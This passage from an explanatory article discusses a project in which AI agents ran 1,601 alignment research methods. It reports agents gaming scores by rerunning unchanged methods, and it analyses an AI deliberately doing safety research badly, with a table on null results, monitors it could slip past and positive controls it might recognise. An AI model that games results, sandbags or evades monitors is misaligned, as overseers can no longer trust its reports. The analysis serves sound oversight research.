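Sharing didn't produce much variety either. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic approach, taken from the best-known paper on the subject. On power-seeking, 95% used a single family of training methods. Scher feared this crowding, though Chen and colleagues found no link between how widely the agents explored and how well they did.

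The agents also showed some of the habits that distort human research. A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these cases, the agent had simply rerun the same method to get a better score from random variation. If someone runs an unchanged method ten times and keeps the best score, that score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. Researchers do the same thing when they repeat an experiment until the result is significant. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that even without cheating, the best of roughly 150 scored methods is likely to look better than it is. They guarded against this by testing the leading methods on a benchmark the agents never saw.

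### What the failed attempts are worth

A project this large produces many unsuccessful methods, and these are unusually well documented. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its idea, data and training settings, and it could not change the text once the score was known. The usual excuse that failures take too long to write up therefore doesn't apply. The article's main text summarizes the methods by type and gives examples, but doesn't mention any public release of all 1,601 papers and their scores. The agents could read about each other's failures during the project, but another company starting the same search may have to repeat them.

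Repeating these failed experiments might not waste much money. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, or about $6 for each of 150 methods, plus half an hour of chip time per method. A report of one failed attempt is worth no more than that to a team that can repeat it for the same price. A record of all the attempts would be worth more, because it could show which families of methods rarely work and save another team most of its search.

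The individual results are also fairly weak evidence. Each benchmark had about 200 test questions on average, and the check for whether a method had made a model less capable could miss a drop of up to 11 to 13 percentage points. Methods that failed after half an hour of training on a small model might succeed with longer training on a large one. Chen and colleagues warn that harder alignment failures may appear only when agents work for days at a time, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. A failed experiment would then cost far more than $6, and sharing its result would matter far more.

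An AI system that deliberately did safety research badly would produce null results for ideas that were right, a problem human laboratories rarely have. Suppose there is some chance that the system does poor work throughout, so that every experiment comes out null, and that otherwise its experiments have 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. The table shows the chance that an idea is right after a series of nulls from the same system, if that chance was 30% before the experiments.

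| Null results from the same system | System certainly honest | 5% chance of deliberately poor work | 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 9.8% | 15% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 11% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 2.6% | 11% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 3.3% | 13% |

Ten null results from an honest system almost rule out an idea. If there is a 25% chance that the system is doing poor work, they leave a 13% chance that the idea is right, which is slightly higher than after two null results. An honest system testing a wrong idea has a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive in ten tries, so ten null results in a row are slight evidence of poor work. More experiments by the same system can't remove the doubt about its work, and a database full of its failures would steer other researchers away from good ideas.

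The safeguards in Chen's project mainly targeted the opposite problem, an agent that makes its results look too good. One monitor did check that the code matched the written description, so an agent couldn't describe a sensible method and secretly run a broken one. But the agent could still choose poor settings and describe them accurately. Chen and colleagues found that their agents weren't trying hard to evade detection, but warn that a different system might manipulate the evaluation.

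Positive controls, which registered reports use, would help laboratories check the null results of AI systems that run experiments. A laboratory could occasionally have the system test a technique that is known to work, without saying so, and throw out the system's null results if it failed to find the effect. This would catch both incompetent and dishonest systems. A system that recognized the control could pass it and do poor work on everything else, so the control would have to look like any other experiment.
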